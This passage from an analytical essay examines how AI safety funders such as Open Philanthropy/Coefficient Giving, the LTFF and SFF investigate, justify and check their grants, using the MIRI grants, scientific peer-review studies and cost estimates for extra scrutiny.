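No later scores have appeared. In June 2026, the version of Prieto's review on the website of the renamed organisation, Coefficient Giving, still had the figures from March 2022. At that time, 1,448 predictions were not yet due. Only about 370 of all the predictions were about outcomes four or more years away, so more than 1,000 must have come due by the spring of 2026. Coefficient Giving closed its fund for forecasting projects on 30 March 2026, but says its own grantmakers still often predict the results of their grants.

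## Does tolerance for failure excuse thin investigation?

A funder that may wait decades for results has to rely heavily on what its staff learn before making a grant. Critics predict that a hits-based funder's staff will learn too little, because tolerance for failure seems to excuse leaving questions unanswered.

The expected value argument for tolerating failure does not excuse thin investigation. Suppose, using invented figures, that a $10 million grant has a 10% chance of a hit worth $150 million and otherwise achieves nothing. Its expected value is $15 million, so the funder gains $5 million on average. Now suppose investigation would expose half of the failures in advance and never reject a hit. The funder would then make only 55% of such grants, spending an average of $5.5 million per proposal and gaining $9.5 million. The investigation is therefore worth up to $4.5 million per proposal.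 A funder of proven programmes, whose $10 million grants fail only 10% of the time, would save $0.5 million per proposal by exposing half of its failures.

Real investigators also turn away some good projects, which is the mistake Karnofsky meant his anti-principles to prevent. In this example, the investigation would still be worthwhile unless it rejected about a third of the hits.

### Two grants to MIRI

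Open Philanthropy's early grantmaking to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) included both a very thorough investigation and the decision that critics most often cite as thinly investigated. MIRI, a nonprofit founded in 2000, was among the first to write in detail about the dangers of advanced AI. In 2013 it turned to full-time technical research, most of it highly theoretical, including work on how a computer should assign probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove.

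In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years. MIRI chose five recent papers and results for review, and Open Philanthropy asked it to favour the work of newer staff, partly to avoid work that one of the reviewers might have helped to write. Seven computer science professors, a graduate student and four technical advisers reviewed some of the papers. Daniel Dewey, who ran the AI programme, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research and why it might matter. The staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

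Reviewers found MIRI's work technically nontrivial but, apart from one paper, not remarkable. The advisers thought the five results together were about what a bright graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. They also doubted that the research would help much if powerful AI came from deep learning, the method behind today's systems, within 20 years. Before the review, MIRI had predicted that outsiders were unlikely to be impressed whether or not it had made real progress, because they would have too little time to discuss the work.

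Open Philanthropy decided to grant MIRI $500,000 for one year. It was unsure of its own assessment, wanted more people with unusual approaches to work on the problem, and thought MIRI deserved some reward for raising it early. Part of the money compensated MIRI for the time its senior staff had spent on the review. Open Philanthropy published an explanation of more than 3,000 words, along with anonymous versions of most of the reviews of the three finished papers. It planned a deeper reassessment after two years. To renew the grant then, it would probably need a stronger case that the research was relevant, impressive results from a newer line of work on machine learning, or some other new benefit.

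In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, 2.5 times as much per year as its previous grant. It explained the decision in about 450 words. The main reason was a very positive review of MIRI's work on "logical induction", a proposed method for assigning probabilities to unproved statements. Open Philanthropy described the reviewer as an outstanding machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety, but did not publish the review or the reviewer's name. It also worried less that a large grant would look like a strong endorsement, because it had by then made several others in the field.

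The new review filled a gap. Logical induction was one of the five results in the 2016 investigation, but only Dewey and one adviser had assessed it, because MIRI had not yet written it up and had asked for confidentiality. However, Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its advisers' opinions, on balance, still left it sceptical of MIRI's research. It had become more confident only that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable".

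For a hits-based funder, one enthusiastic expert can reasonably count for more than several lukewarm ones, because a project with a small chance of enormous value may well divide opinion. But how much weight that enthusiasm deserves depends on how many experts the funder asked. Suppose 10% of qualified experts would be enthusiastic about a mediocre research programme. A funder that consulted one expert would have a 10% chance of being misled, while a funder that consulted 13 and relied on the most enthusiastic would have a 75% chance (1 − 0.9¹³). Open Philanthropy said it had not previously found anyone so well qualified who was so excited about MIRI's work, but it did not say how many people it had asked.

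### A philosopher's complaint

In 2018 a philosopher of science who studies how to recognise promising research objected to the larger grant. She accepted that AI risk deserved funding, but pointed out that the grant was more than twice the size of a European Research Council starting grant, a prestigious award of about €1.5 million, and that Open Philanthropy had explained it far more briefly than the earlier $500,000 grant. When she asked what criteria Open Philanthropy had used, a staff member replied that the decision rested largely on the reviewer's reasoning, and that the organisation had no permission to share that reasoning or the reviewer's identity.

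She also complained, less convincingly, that MIRI had published very little in peer-reviewed journals. Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, and a commenter pointed out that a respectable conference had accepted parts of the logical induction paper in 2017. By his rough comparison, MIRI produced about as many peer-reviewed papers per researcher as Norwegian computer scientists did.

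She wanted Open Philanthropy to announce the questions it hoped to answer, invite proposals from anyone, and have a panel of experts choose among them. It could start with about €1.5 million, enough for a team of five for five years, and extend the grant only if the team met agreed milestones. It could also reduce its risk by funding two groups.

A defender of the grant replied by quoting Karnofsky's anti-principles about written justification and looking overconfident. He thought organisations use panels when they want decisions that are easy to defend, and that one person rewarded for good results would choose better. He suggested a $10 million bonus for a grantmaker who achieved a large enough success, such as averting a global catastrophe, within ten years. He also argued that no established group of experts was qualified to judge such a new field, and that an open call would encourage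 researchers to relabel their existing work.

The philosopher answered that describing a policy does not show that it works. If a charity published the same principles on its website, donors would know how it operated but not whether it did any good. She thought a single reviewer might be biased or overlook something, and that Open Philanthropy could have published the reasoning without the name. It had done this for most of the 2016 reviews, although one of the four advisers had not given permission even then.

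The defender advised people to judge Open Philanthropy by its hiring, its choice of causes, and its leaders' willingness to change their minds, rather than by its least transparent grant. This is a sensible way to decide how far to trust an organisation, but it doesn't let an outsider discover that a particular grant was a mistake. He later fairly restated her complaint as asking why people acted as though they could know the strategy was good when they lacked the information to assess it. She agreed that this was her point. The anti-principles explain why the write-up was short, but they do not answer her complaint. Another commenter, who also opposed using panels, made much the same observation.

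Her complaint combines three objections, which call for different evidence and different remedies:

- Staff investigated too little before making the grant.
- They published too little of what they found.
- They relied too heavily on one person's judgment.

For the 2017 grant, the complaint about publication is clearly right, since readers could not see the main reasoning behind the decision. The complaint about one person is mostly right. But Open Philanthropy investigated enough overall, because it could build on the 2016 review, which was remarkably thorough for a grant of $500,000. However, most of that review counted against the research.

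Hits-based giving does not rule out the procedure she wanted, and Open Philanthropy has sometimes used parts of it. It helped fund an earlier open call by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, in which a panel reviewed the proposals. Open Philanthropy thought its adviser's presence at the panel's meetings had been valuable and might have kept money away from harmful projects, though this was unlikely. Years later, in *A Call for AI Safety Research*, it invited proposals on a list of topics and expected to spend about $40 million on them within five months.

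### More judges, fewer reasons

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI two more large grants for general support, and no longer let a single officer set the amount. The word counts in the table are approximate.

| Year | Amount | How Open Philanthropy decided | Length of public explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 for one year | Staff decided after 12 people had reviewed MIRI's work | Over 3,000 words |
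| 2017 | $3,750,000 over three years | Staff relied largely on one new review | 450 words |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 over two years | A committee averaged its members' votes | 140 words |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 over two years | A committee averaged its members' votes | 90 words |

These four grants total $14.6 million. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — AI Safety Retraining Program* (2018) records a further $150,000 for a project to help programmers and other technical people move into AI safety.

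The committee consisted of Open Philanthropy staff and trusted outside advisers. They read material the grantees had submitted, met to discuss it, and each proposed how to divide a fixed budget among several organisations. Open Philanthropy then averaged the proposals, rather than using a majority or consensus, to leave room for individual judgment and preserve its "hits-based philosophy".

A committee addresses the complaint about relying on one person, but its members do not necessarily investigate more. In *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*, Open Philanthropy wrote that it had found it hard to understand each grantee's strengths, weaknesses and impact, and admitted that it was not providing "the level of accountability, oversight and vetting that we ideally would like". It also believed that some individual donors gave to these grantees because they mistakenly assumed Open Philanthropy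 had investigated them more deeply. It closed the committee in February 2022 and passed the work to two of its teams.

In the MIRI case, this is the best evidence for the critics' prediction, because the funder itself thought its scrutiny was inadequate. But the funder blamed the difficulty of understanding the grantees, and did not claim that hits-based giving made more scrutiny unnecessary.

The committee's explanations also showed no sign of the reassessment planned in 2016. In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019), Open Philanthropy wrote only that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before. It used the same wording for the 2020 grant, which was about 15 times the size of the first. Readers could not tell whether anyone had found the stronger case for MIRI's research that Open Philanthropy had once expected to need.

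MIRI came to rely more on Open Philanthropy as the explanations for the grants got shorter. In *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), MIRI told supporters that Open Philanthropy might give more if other sources provided enough to keep its share at half or less. MIRI (2020) expected Open Philanthropy's money to cover about 60% of its budget for the next two years. That figure includes $1.46 million of the new grant that came from Ben Delo, co-founder of a cryptocurrency trading platform.

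A large grant can also spare an organisation from having to persuade other donors. MIRI (2024) said it had not run a formal fundraiser since 2019, partly because it received major support in 2020 and 2021 and partly because it scaled back its research ambitions while it reconsidered its strategy in 2021 and 2022. It has since shifted its focus from technical research to warning the public about superintelligent AI. When MIRI (2025) asked for donations again, it sought $6 million, with SFF matching the first $1.6 million. It raised $3.4 million including the match, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026).

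MIRI's change of direction is consistent with the doubts Open Philanthropy's advisers expressed in 2016. It doesn't show that the grants were careless, since a careful funder might have made the same bet and lost. It also doesn't show that the money achieved nothing, because the 2016 case for MIRI rested partly on benefits other than its research.

### Candour and limited time at other funders

The LTFF published its reasons for grants in unusual detail in 2019. In the round announced that April, it recommended $923,150 in grants after its managers voted independently and then discussed the applications. The manager most enthusiastic about a grant usually wrote its explanation. One manager thought funders in effective altruism generally gave too little feedback, so he tried to give his real reasons and biggest doubts, even where he could have offered a more defensible argument.

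As a result, readers could see exactly where the fund had investigated little:

- One manager recommended three independent researchers, giving as part of his reason in each case that he learned a lot about AI safety whenever they talked. He had co-founded a company with one of them. Researchers at MIRI were to assess the quality of their work later.
- Another manager supported a doctoral student although he doubted that the student's line of research would solve the main problems. He relied on the opinions of other researchers he trusted, and would probably not have recommended the grant without them.
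- The same manager recommended giving copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel meant to teach scientific thinking, to participants in mathematics competitions. He did not know the person in charge and had little information about the team, but noted that it was working with two groups experienced in similar projects.
- He felt least confident about a grant for someone to study AI before starting a doctorate. He had heard good reports of the applicant but had not had time to examine them. He was more comfortable with this because the grant was the smallest of the round and seemed unlikely to do much harm.

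A critic could object to each of these decisions only because the managers had been candid, so the LTFF's write-ups are poor evidence that it investigated less than other funders. If outsiders make specific criticisms only of funders who explain themselves, funders will learn to publish less. The write-ups are better evidence that hits-based reasoning can lead a manager to investigate less, since in one, a manager openly treated a small grant with little downside as needing fewer checks. That is reasonable for a small grant but would be a poor excuse for a grant of $10 million.

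SFF's recommenders have little time for each application. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), who had taken part in the process three times, reports in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that in 2024 and 2025 he worked well beyond the required hours and still had "no way to do a serious investigation of all the potentially exciting applications". He relied substantially on rules of thumb, and he urged anyone planning a large donation to do their own research instead of depending on his.

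He also argues against too much investigation. Applying for grants takes time and energy from the people doing the work, and those who must regularly justify themselves may choose projects that are easy to explain over the ones they think best. He would like more donors to give unconditional support to individuals they trust, especially as a reward for their past work. MIRI's experience in 2016 supports his point about the burden on applicants, since its staff spent so long on the review that Open Philanthropy thought it owed them something. But a funder can avoid much of this burden by reading an applicant's existing work and speaking to the people who have used it.

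People sometimes invoke hits-based giving where it has little bearing. When critics attacked a non-AI grant from Open Philanthropy to an organisation called Helena, a defender pointed out that the funder openly followed a hits-based approach. A commenter replied that this was mostly irrelevant. The approach might excuse Helena's inexperience if everything else looked promising, the commenter argued, but a hits-based funder still needs specific reasons to think a grant could have a very large effect and to prefer it to other projects in the same area. The defender thought the inexperience was a serious enough criticism to answer, but agreed that a hits-based approach doesn't mean "throwing money at everything".

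### A hundred million dollars in six weeks

Coefficient Giving now makes much larger decisions, and faster. It reports that it committed $352 million to AI safety, security and field-building in August 2026 alone. Most of the grants above $20 million that it has ever made for global catastrophic risks date from this year. It has deliberately shortened its investigations and removed steps that caused delay, especially for grants it considers clearly good enough. In one case, it took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, to set up an institute that would draw top mathematicians into AI safety.

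Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution recruits and how much computing power it needs. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder at the start, so no other grantmaker has had to assess the plan for itself.

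In 2016 Dewey spent about one hour on MIRI for every $5,000 that Open Philanthropy granted. One person working only on Resolution for six 40-hour weeks would have spent one hour for every $667,000, and ten people would have spent one for every $67,000. A grant 320 times as large doesn't need 320 times as much investigation, and Coefficient Giving's staff may have known Irving's work well before the first conversation. Still, a defender of the policy would expect effort to rise with the size of a grant, and six weeks limits how much it can have risen.

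The conditions on the $52 million reduce the amount at risk, but they mainly test whether Resolution can grow. A team can hire well and use a lot of computing power without making progress. Progress will also be hard to judge, because Resolution hopes either to advance towards AI systems that people can trust with more confidence or to find evidence of why this is difficult. Discovering a useful fact about an obstacle would be an achievement, but a reviewer would need some way to distinguish it from a lack of progress.

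Coefficient Giving describes staff time as the main limit on its impact but does not state how many people investigate its AI grants. The $1 billion it expects to commit to AI in 2026 would come to $40 million per investigator if it had 25 investigators, or $20 million if it had 50. Its AI spending will have grown about sixfold since 2024, so each investigator will be responsible for more money unless the staff has grown as fast. Larger grants partly offset this by reducing the number of separate decisions.

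The published reasoning is often brief. The description of an $11.5 million grant in 2025, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)*, is about 60 words long. It covers what the recipient works on and when it was last funded, but not why Coefficient Giving expected the money to do good. Manifund notes that some of Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants are not public. But Coefficient Giving has named the staff who recommended two of its biggest recent grants: more than $70 million for Redwood Research, a technical research lab, and $68 million for Epoch AI. Outsiders therefore know whose judgment to question if these grants disappoint, though they can see little of the reasoning.

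The organisation also wants to fund people who have not yet started anything. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, launched in September 2026, is an open call for founders of new AI safety initiatives, with talent scouts and a bounty for successful referrals. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets out three levels of funding:

- $200,000 to $2 million to develop an idea and build a team over 9–18 months;
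- $2 million to $20 million to launch and expand an organisation over 18–36 months;
- $20 million to $200 million or more for an outstanding founding team or an organisation with a strong record.

Promising candidates submit a proposal and then attend a short pitch meeting, though especially strong ones may skip the proposal. Coefficient Giving aims to decide soon after the meeting. The smallest grants fit the case for investing in stages, but founders may apply for the next level after as little as three months, when they may have little to show beyond early enthusiasm. Coefficient Giving warns founders that they will have "limited feedback loops". The page describes the same process for every level and does not explain what further checks a request for $20 million would receive.

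Coefficient Giving justifies its speed mainly by urgency. It believes that AI capable of transforming the world may arrive within a few years, and that organisations need time to hire and plan before then. This argument differs from tolerance for failure, and it can be tested using the example at the start of the section. If an investigation exposes half of the future failures, it is worth doing unless the delay reduces the value of a hit by more than 30%. For a funder that expects to have three years, a three-month delay would use about 8% of that time. If value falls in proportion to lost time, the funder should accept the delay.

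The answer changes if investigators are bad at spotting failures. If they could expose only 10% of them, the investigation would be worth doing only if the delay reduced a hit's value by less than 6%, and a three-month delay would be too long. The venture capitalists that Kerr and his co-authors studied were poor at predicting their own hits, which is some reason to take this possibility seriously.

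## Is rigorous grantmaking possible for a risk without precedent?

Besides citing urgency, funders of AI safety make the broader argument that nobody knows how to investigate these grants rigorously, no matter how much time they have, because the risk has no precedent.

### The funders' reply

Insurers can price fire insurance because many houses have burned down. No AI system has caused a catastrophe on the scale that AI safety funders fear, so funders have no past cases from which to estimate how likely one is or learn which precautions would prevent it. They would have such evidence only after a catastrophe had happened.

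Funders also have no obvious group of experts to consult. In the dispute over the 2017 grant to MIRI, the grant's defender said Open Philanthropy had once believed that AI experts agreed highly capable AI would not be a big problem, but had since concluded that nobody had the expertise to forecast what such systems would do or when they would arrive. He thought machine learning researchers were much better at judging whether a technique would soon be practical. If he was right, a panel of eminent computer scientists would look authoritative without being qualified to forecast the risk.

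Reviewers in a young field also have few published papers to judge, and researchers still disagree about which problems they should be solving. A funder that insisted on a strong publication record would favour people who had succeeded in an older field, whose methods may not suit the new one.

Every extra step in evaluating grants would lengthen the queue of proposals while AI keeps advancing. In 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient Giving, says that the pace of change "is unprecedented, and the world is not prepared". The people who could investigate more thoroughly are also scarce. Hazell (2026) guessed in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. In two and a half years on Coefficient Giving's AI policy team, he regularly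 saw staff reject proposals that were probably good enough, or leave them waiting too long, because they had no time to evaluate them.

Peter Favaloro, who made technical AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, also said that a shortage of grantmakers held back the programme. But he added that his team had looked for the opportunities it was missing and was somewhat surprised by how few excellent projects were ready to fund. More staff time might therefore have produced fewer good grants than one would expect from the queue.

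### What the reply rules out

Critics who ask for rigour may want evidence that a grant will reduce the risk of catastrophe, and funders are right that they usually can't provide it. Critics may instead want funders to follow procedures that expose mistakes, which is possible even if no such catastrophe has happened before. Funders can have a second person review the proposal, write down predictions, agree milestones with the grantee and publish their reasons.

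Suppose a team wants to prove that a certain way of training an AI system will keep it honest. Mathematicians can check the proof, former colleagues can say whether the team finishes what it starts, and engineers at AI companies can say whether they would use the method. Nobody can say with confidence whether the method would prevent a catastrophe, which is the most important question. But experts can answer the other three, and a bad answer to any of them would be enough to make the project fail.

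The philosopher who objected to the MIRI grant made a similar point, that experts can judge whether an idea is promising before they can judge whether it is true. She used an example from geology. When Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents move, he was far more confident than his evidence allowed, and many geologists dismissed the idea. She thought they were wrong to dismiss it because, despite its many problems, the theory offered clear lines of research.

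The grant's defender replied that AI safety researchers had not yet agreed on the questions, let alone the methods. One of the field's founders had spent three years writing to convey his basic intuitions, and had reached only a small group. But the defender also said that it would be excellent to have a list of questions for the field, with a description of what a successful project should achieve in five years. He thought the list would be hard to write, but did not say it would be impossible.

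Coefficient Giving does not claim that rigorous grantmaking is impossible for such a risk. It reports that grantees' past performance predicts their future results, and calls this one of its most consistent findings. This is a kind of base rate, though for people rather than catastrophes, and staff could have found it only by comparing grantees' earlier work with their later work.

Early research can have milestones too. In August 2023, four people with grant budgets from Manifund gave $143,000 for work on developmental interpretability, which studies how structure forms inside a neural network during training. According to Manifund's *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, success meant finding out whether the approach was worth pursuing, rather than producing major results. The reviewer could identify this milestone despite admitting to being poorly placed to judge the approach's chances. The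 grant launched a research group called Timaeus, which later merged with Resolution. Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution shows that another funder was impressed, but not that the work made AI safer. But an informed outsider could have checked the original milestone within a year or two.

The argument about delay applies only to steps that come before the decision. Staff can write a prediction in minutes, and they can publish their reasons or check the results after the grantee has the money. But a second review takes time, so a funder in a hurry has some reason to skip it.

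Confidentiality is a more serious obstacle to publishing reasons. Hazell wrote that many of the most impressive successes he knew of were too sensitive to describe, which left him saying "trust me bro". Some policy work probably has to stay private, but not because the risk is unprecedented, and a funder could still show the records to an outsider who agreed to keep them secret.

A critic who had run an AI policy advocacy group wanted funders to use a more formal procedure. He had previously spent five years refereeing grant competitions for homelessness services that awarded points for stated results. A housing programme could get up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised and up to three for enrolling its clients in health insurance. He found no comparable scoring at the major AI safety funders, and said his own group had never learned what its donors expected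 for their $2 million.

He accepted that AI policy gives funders very little feedback, but he still wanted written criteria because they would force grantmakers to decide what mattered most and let others criticise the choice. A grantmaker who disagreed with a score could override it, but would have to explain why in writing. The override matters because progress in AI safety is harder to count than apartments, and points for citations or meetings with legislators would reward activity that may achieve nothing.

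### What science funders have found

Scientific research also depends on rare successes that are hard to predict, and economists have compared ways of funding it. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) studied biologists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American research charity that tolerates early failure. The institute funds scientists for five years at a time and largely lets them choose their projects. Ordinary grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder, lasted three to five years, had more specific aims, and stopped at once if the agency did not renew them, according to MIT News.

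The economists tracked 73 scientists whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995, following their work through 2006. Because these scientists were already distinguished, the economists compared them mainly with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They also compared them with 92 recipients of a special NIH award for highly promising projects, and adjusted for differences in the scientists' earlier achievements.

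Economists estimated that Howard Hughes support increased scientists' output of papers by 39% compared with the prizewinners, and the number of their papers among the most cited 1% by 96%. The supported scientists also published 35% more papers that attracted fewer citations than their least-cited earlier work, and they were more likely to take up new topics, as measured by the keywords attached to their papers.

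This is the best evidence that tolerating failure can produce more hits. The increase in flops also makes it harder to argue that the institute simply picked people who were about to do well, because such people should have had fewer flops. Still, the science blog Nintil suspects the effect is too large to be true, and notes that Azoulay himself was unsure how well the model would work beyond a narrow elite. The institute also offered freedom, longer support and prestige along with tolerance of failure, so the study cannot show how much of the effect came from that tolerance.

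The Howard Hughes scientists won their places in a demanding competition, and leading scientists reviewed their work before the institute decided whether to renew their support. Those who lost it got two years of funding to wind down. The study therefore supports tolerating failure only alongside careful selection and later review.

Studies of expert panels are less favourable to reviewers. Li and Agha (2015), in *Big Names or Big Ideas*, examined more than 130,000 projects that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 19% fewer high-impact papers, so the panels had some ability to predict success. But Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH Peer Review Percentile Scores Are Poorly Predictive of Grant Productivity*, reanalysed the data for only the proposals that had scored in the top fifth and found that the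 scores were poor predictors of which projects would do best.

Individual reviewers may hardly agree at all. In *Low Agreement Among Reviewers Evaluating the Same NIH Grant Applications*, Pier and colleagues (2018) had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications in a replica of the NIH review process. Different reviewers' scores for the same application were no more alike than scores for different applications. All 25 had eventually won funding, so reviewers might well have agreed about weaker ones.

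Panels also seem to dislike novelty. Boudreau, Guinan, Lakhani and Riedl (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, randomly assigned 142 medical researchers to score 150 short proposals. The reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel ideas and to ideas close to their own expertise. This supports Open Philanthropy's preference for individual judgment, which Karnofsky (2016) described as deliberate in *Evolution of my views on potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence*. But the same studies give little reason to trust a lone grantmaker, who may be as unreliable as the individual reviewers Pier and her colleagues observed.

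If experts can reject weak proposals but can't rank strong ones, a funder might do as well by drawing lots among the strong ones. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has done this since 2013 for its Explorer Grants, which support unusual ideas. A panel decides which proposals are workable and could transform their field, and a random draw picks the winners from these. Liu and colleagues (2020), in *The Acceptability of Using a Lottery to Allocate Research Funding*, surveyed applicants and found that 63% favoured using a lottery for these grants and 25% opposed it. Most said the lottery had not changed how long they spent on their applications.

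The survey shows that applicants accept lotteries, but it does not show that lotteries produce better research. Lotteries help accountability mainly by creating a fair comparison. Applicants who lose the draw are on average as good as those who win, so the funder can follow both groups and estimate its counterfactual impact. An AI safety fund could try this with small grants to individuals near its cut-off, where it has little confidence in its ranking. A lottery would make no sense for a grant like Resolution's, which had no close substitutes.

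### Three ways to use more than one judge

AI safety already has several funders that combine different people's judgments. The most conventional is the Alignment Project, run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* reports that £27 million is available for about 60 projects, an average of £450,000 each. Researchers can also get computing power and advice from the institute's scientists. The backers include OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, as well as government agencies and philanthropists.

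The project's expert advisory board includes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser. Such experts can check whether a proposal is technically sound without claiming to know when dangerous AI will arrive. The institute opened the project in July 2025 and announced the awards in February 2026. Members of Parliament can also question ministers about how the government spends its share, a check that no private foundation faces.

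A call for research proposals is likely to miss hits that do not start out as research. MATS, for example, is a training programme and would have been an odd fit. Someone who needs six months to look for an idea would also struggle to write a convincing application.

SFF takes more care to protect unusual projects. Each recommender estimates how much good additional money would do at each applicant. A computer program then lets the recommenders take turns assigning small sums to whichever applicant they value most, given what the others have already assigned. Tallinn and any other funders see the results and make the final decisions.

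Suppose one of six recommenders rates a strange project 10 out of 10 and the other five rate it 0, while all six rate a sensible project 3. If projects were ranked by average score, the strange one would lose, 1.7 to 3. Under SFF's system, its one enthusiast can still give it money. This avoids the compromises that Karnofsky distrusted and exposes the enthusiast to scrutiny from colleagues who have read the same application. A project is most at risk if nobody has time to understand it, which is a real danger given how little time Mowshowitz said recommenders have.

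The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) can be slow. One applicant reported waiting about five months for a decision, which led to a grant of $90,000. To help with this, SFF lets some people make "speculation grants" before the main round ends. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* reports that the 2025 round recommended $34.33 million, of which $6.15 million had already gone out as speculation grants. Another $0.59 million had gone out beyond what the round finally recommended for the same organisations. By this rough test, the slower process endorsed about 91% of the early money. The recommenders may have been reluctant to contradict their colleagues, but the figures suggest that a funder can pay quickly and still have others review the decision.

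A newer platform, grantmaking.ai, tries to be both fast and open. Brooks (2026), in *We’re building grantmaking.ai*, promised decisions within weeks on grants of $5,000 to $50,000, with all applications, reviews and decisions public. By the time the first $1 million round opened in June, applicants could keep some sensitive details private. Brooks (2026), in *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*, named three reviewers: Gavin Leech, a researcher with a doctorate in AI; Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS; and Marcus Abramovitch, a trader and donor. They aimed to finish within about a month of the launch and 15 days after the priority deadline. Grantees had to promise short public updates every quarter.

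Anyone could comment on an application, and the organisers set aside $100,000 for the best commenters to give away. This rewards people for good criticism, which few funders do. One reader warned that reviewers might follow the first comments or favour familiar names, and suggested collecting their opinions privately before showing them the discussion. Brooks said the team had considered hiding reviewers' scores from one another but decided against it for this round. That was a mistake if the aim was independent opinions, because three reviewers who can see each other's scores may provide little more information than one.

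Brooks also acknowledged that the platform might become a popularity contest and that public criticism could hurt applicants. The platform would probably work worst for projects where few readers have the background to follow the case for funding. It is better suited to small grants that larger funders lack the time to examine.

### The price of a second opinion

The cost of extra scrutiny depends mostly on whose time it takes. Suppose a funder is considering a hypothetical $5 million grant with a 10% chance of a hit worth $75 million, for an expected value of $7.5 million. An outside reviewer spends 80 hours on the proposal, and the applicant spends 20 hours answering questions. If everyone's time costs $200 an hour, the review costs $20,000, or 0.4% of the grant.

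The review also delays the decision by two weeks. If there are three years to act and value falls in proportion to lost time, as assumed earlier, the delay has an expected cost of about $96,000, almost five times the cost of the review itself.

Two years later, another outsider spends 160 hours checking what the grant achieved, with 40 hours of help from the grantee. This costs $40,000 and causes no delay. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* describes a cheaper version, in which the blog's author asks all grantees in his small programme to fill in a form after one year and again after three. Many had not replied, some because the request went to spam. A paid reviewer can follow up with those who do not reply, whose projects may have gone worse than the others.

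The second review, the delay and the later check together cost about $156,000, or 3% of the grant. To justify this cost, they would have to raise the chance of a hit from 10% to 10.2%.

The cost is much higher if the reviewer is one of the funder's own grantmakers. Hazell estimated that each grantmaker directs tens of millions of dollars a year. Someone who directs $20 million over 2,000 working hours directs $10,000 an hour. If those grants do 50% more good than they cost, as in this example, spending 80 hours on a colleague's proposal gives up $400,000 of value elsewhere. The chance of a hit would then have to rise to 10.7%. This is close to a worst case because it assumes that the $20 million would otherwise sit unspent.

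The table shows how often each check would have to prevent a failed $5 million grant to pay for itself, if it never stopped a hit.

| Check | Cost | Failures it must prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Outside reviewer, no delay | $20,000 | One in every 250 proposals |
| Outside reviewer, two-week delay | $116,000 | One in every 43 proposals |
| Reviewer from the funder's staff, two-week delay | $500,000 | One in every 10 proposals |
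| Outside check after two years | $40,000 | One in every 125 requests for renewal |

*Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, an essay of advice for new grantmakers, explains why their time may be so valuable. It compares grants with a funder's "bar", the least good per dollar that the funder will accept. A grantmaker who finds a $1 million project that does ten times as much good per dollar as the bar adds $9 million in value. One who directs $1 million to a project at 1.5 times the bar, instead of one exactly at it, adds only $500,000. The first grantmaker adds 18 times as much value, so the essay advises grantmakers to spend their time looking for outstanding projects instead of sorting ordinary ones.

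This is a good reason to keep grantmakers out of routine reviews, but not to skip review altogether, because a funder can hire outsiders, and somebody may have badly overestimated a project that seems ten times better than the bar. Some funders have responded to the shortage by considering fewer people. FAR.AI, a research organisation that gives out grants with $12 million from Open Philanthropy, says in *Grantmaking* that it has limited capacity to evaluate applicants, so it can consider only researchers nominated by experts with a strong track record. That saves time but excludes researchers whom no such expert knows.

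Reviewers can also reject hits. In the example, rejecting a hit loses $70 million, net of the grant, while rejecting a failure saves $5 million, so one rejected hit cancels out the savings from 14 rejected failures. But there are only nine failures for every hit, so a reviewer who rejected proposals at random would do more harm than good. To be useful, a reviewer would have to be about 1.6 times as likely to reject a failure as a hit. The NIH studies suggest that experts might manage this when screening out weak proposals but not when choosing among strong ones.

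A funder can reduce this danger by not giving the second reviewer a veto. The grant investigator would have to answer the reviewer's objections in writing, but could then make the grant. An investigator could still back a strange idea that no one else supported, and anyone who checked the grant two years later could see whether the investigator or the reviewer had been right.

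## Does the money go to a circle of trusted insiders?

A grantmaker who is free to back a strange idea that no one else supports is also free to back a friend's. Critics say that AI safety money circulates among people who already know one another. Their complaint combines three claims:

- A few recipients get much of the money.
- The recipients have social ties to the people who decide.
- The ties explain the grants better than the merit of the work does.

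Only the third would show favouritism. The first two could be true of a fair funder, because there may be few excellent projects and the people running them may be well known.

### A few very large grants

Funders differ greatly in how widely they spread their money. The table's figures for Coefficient Giving and SFF come from Manifund, and those for the LTFF come from a report by Asya Bergal and other LTFF managers.

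| Funder and period | Grants | Money | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, 2025 | 232 | $409.3 million | $1.8 million |
| Coefficient Giving, 2026 to 1 November | 88 | $286.9 million | $3.3 million |
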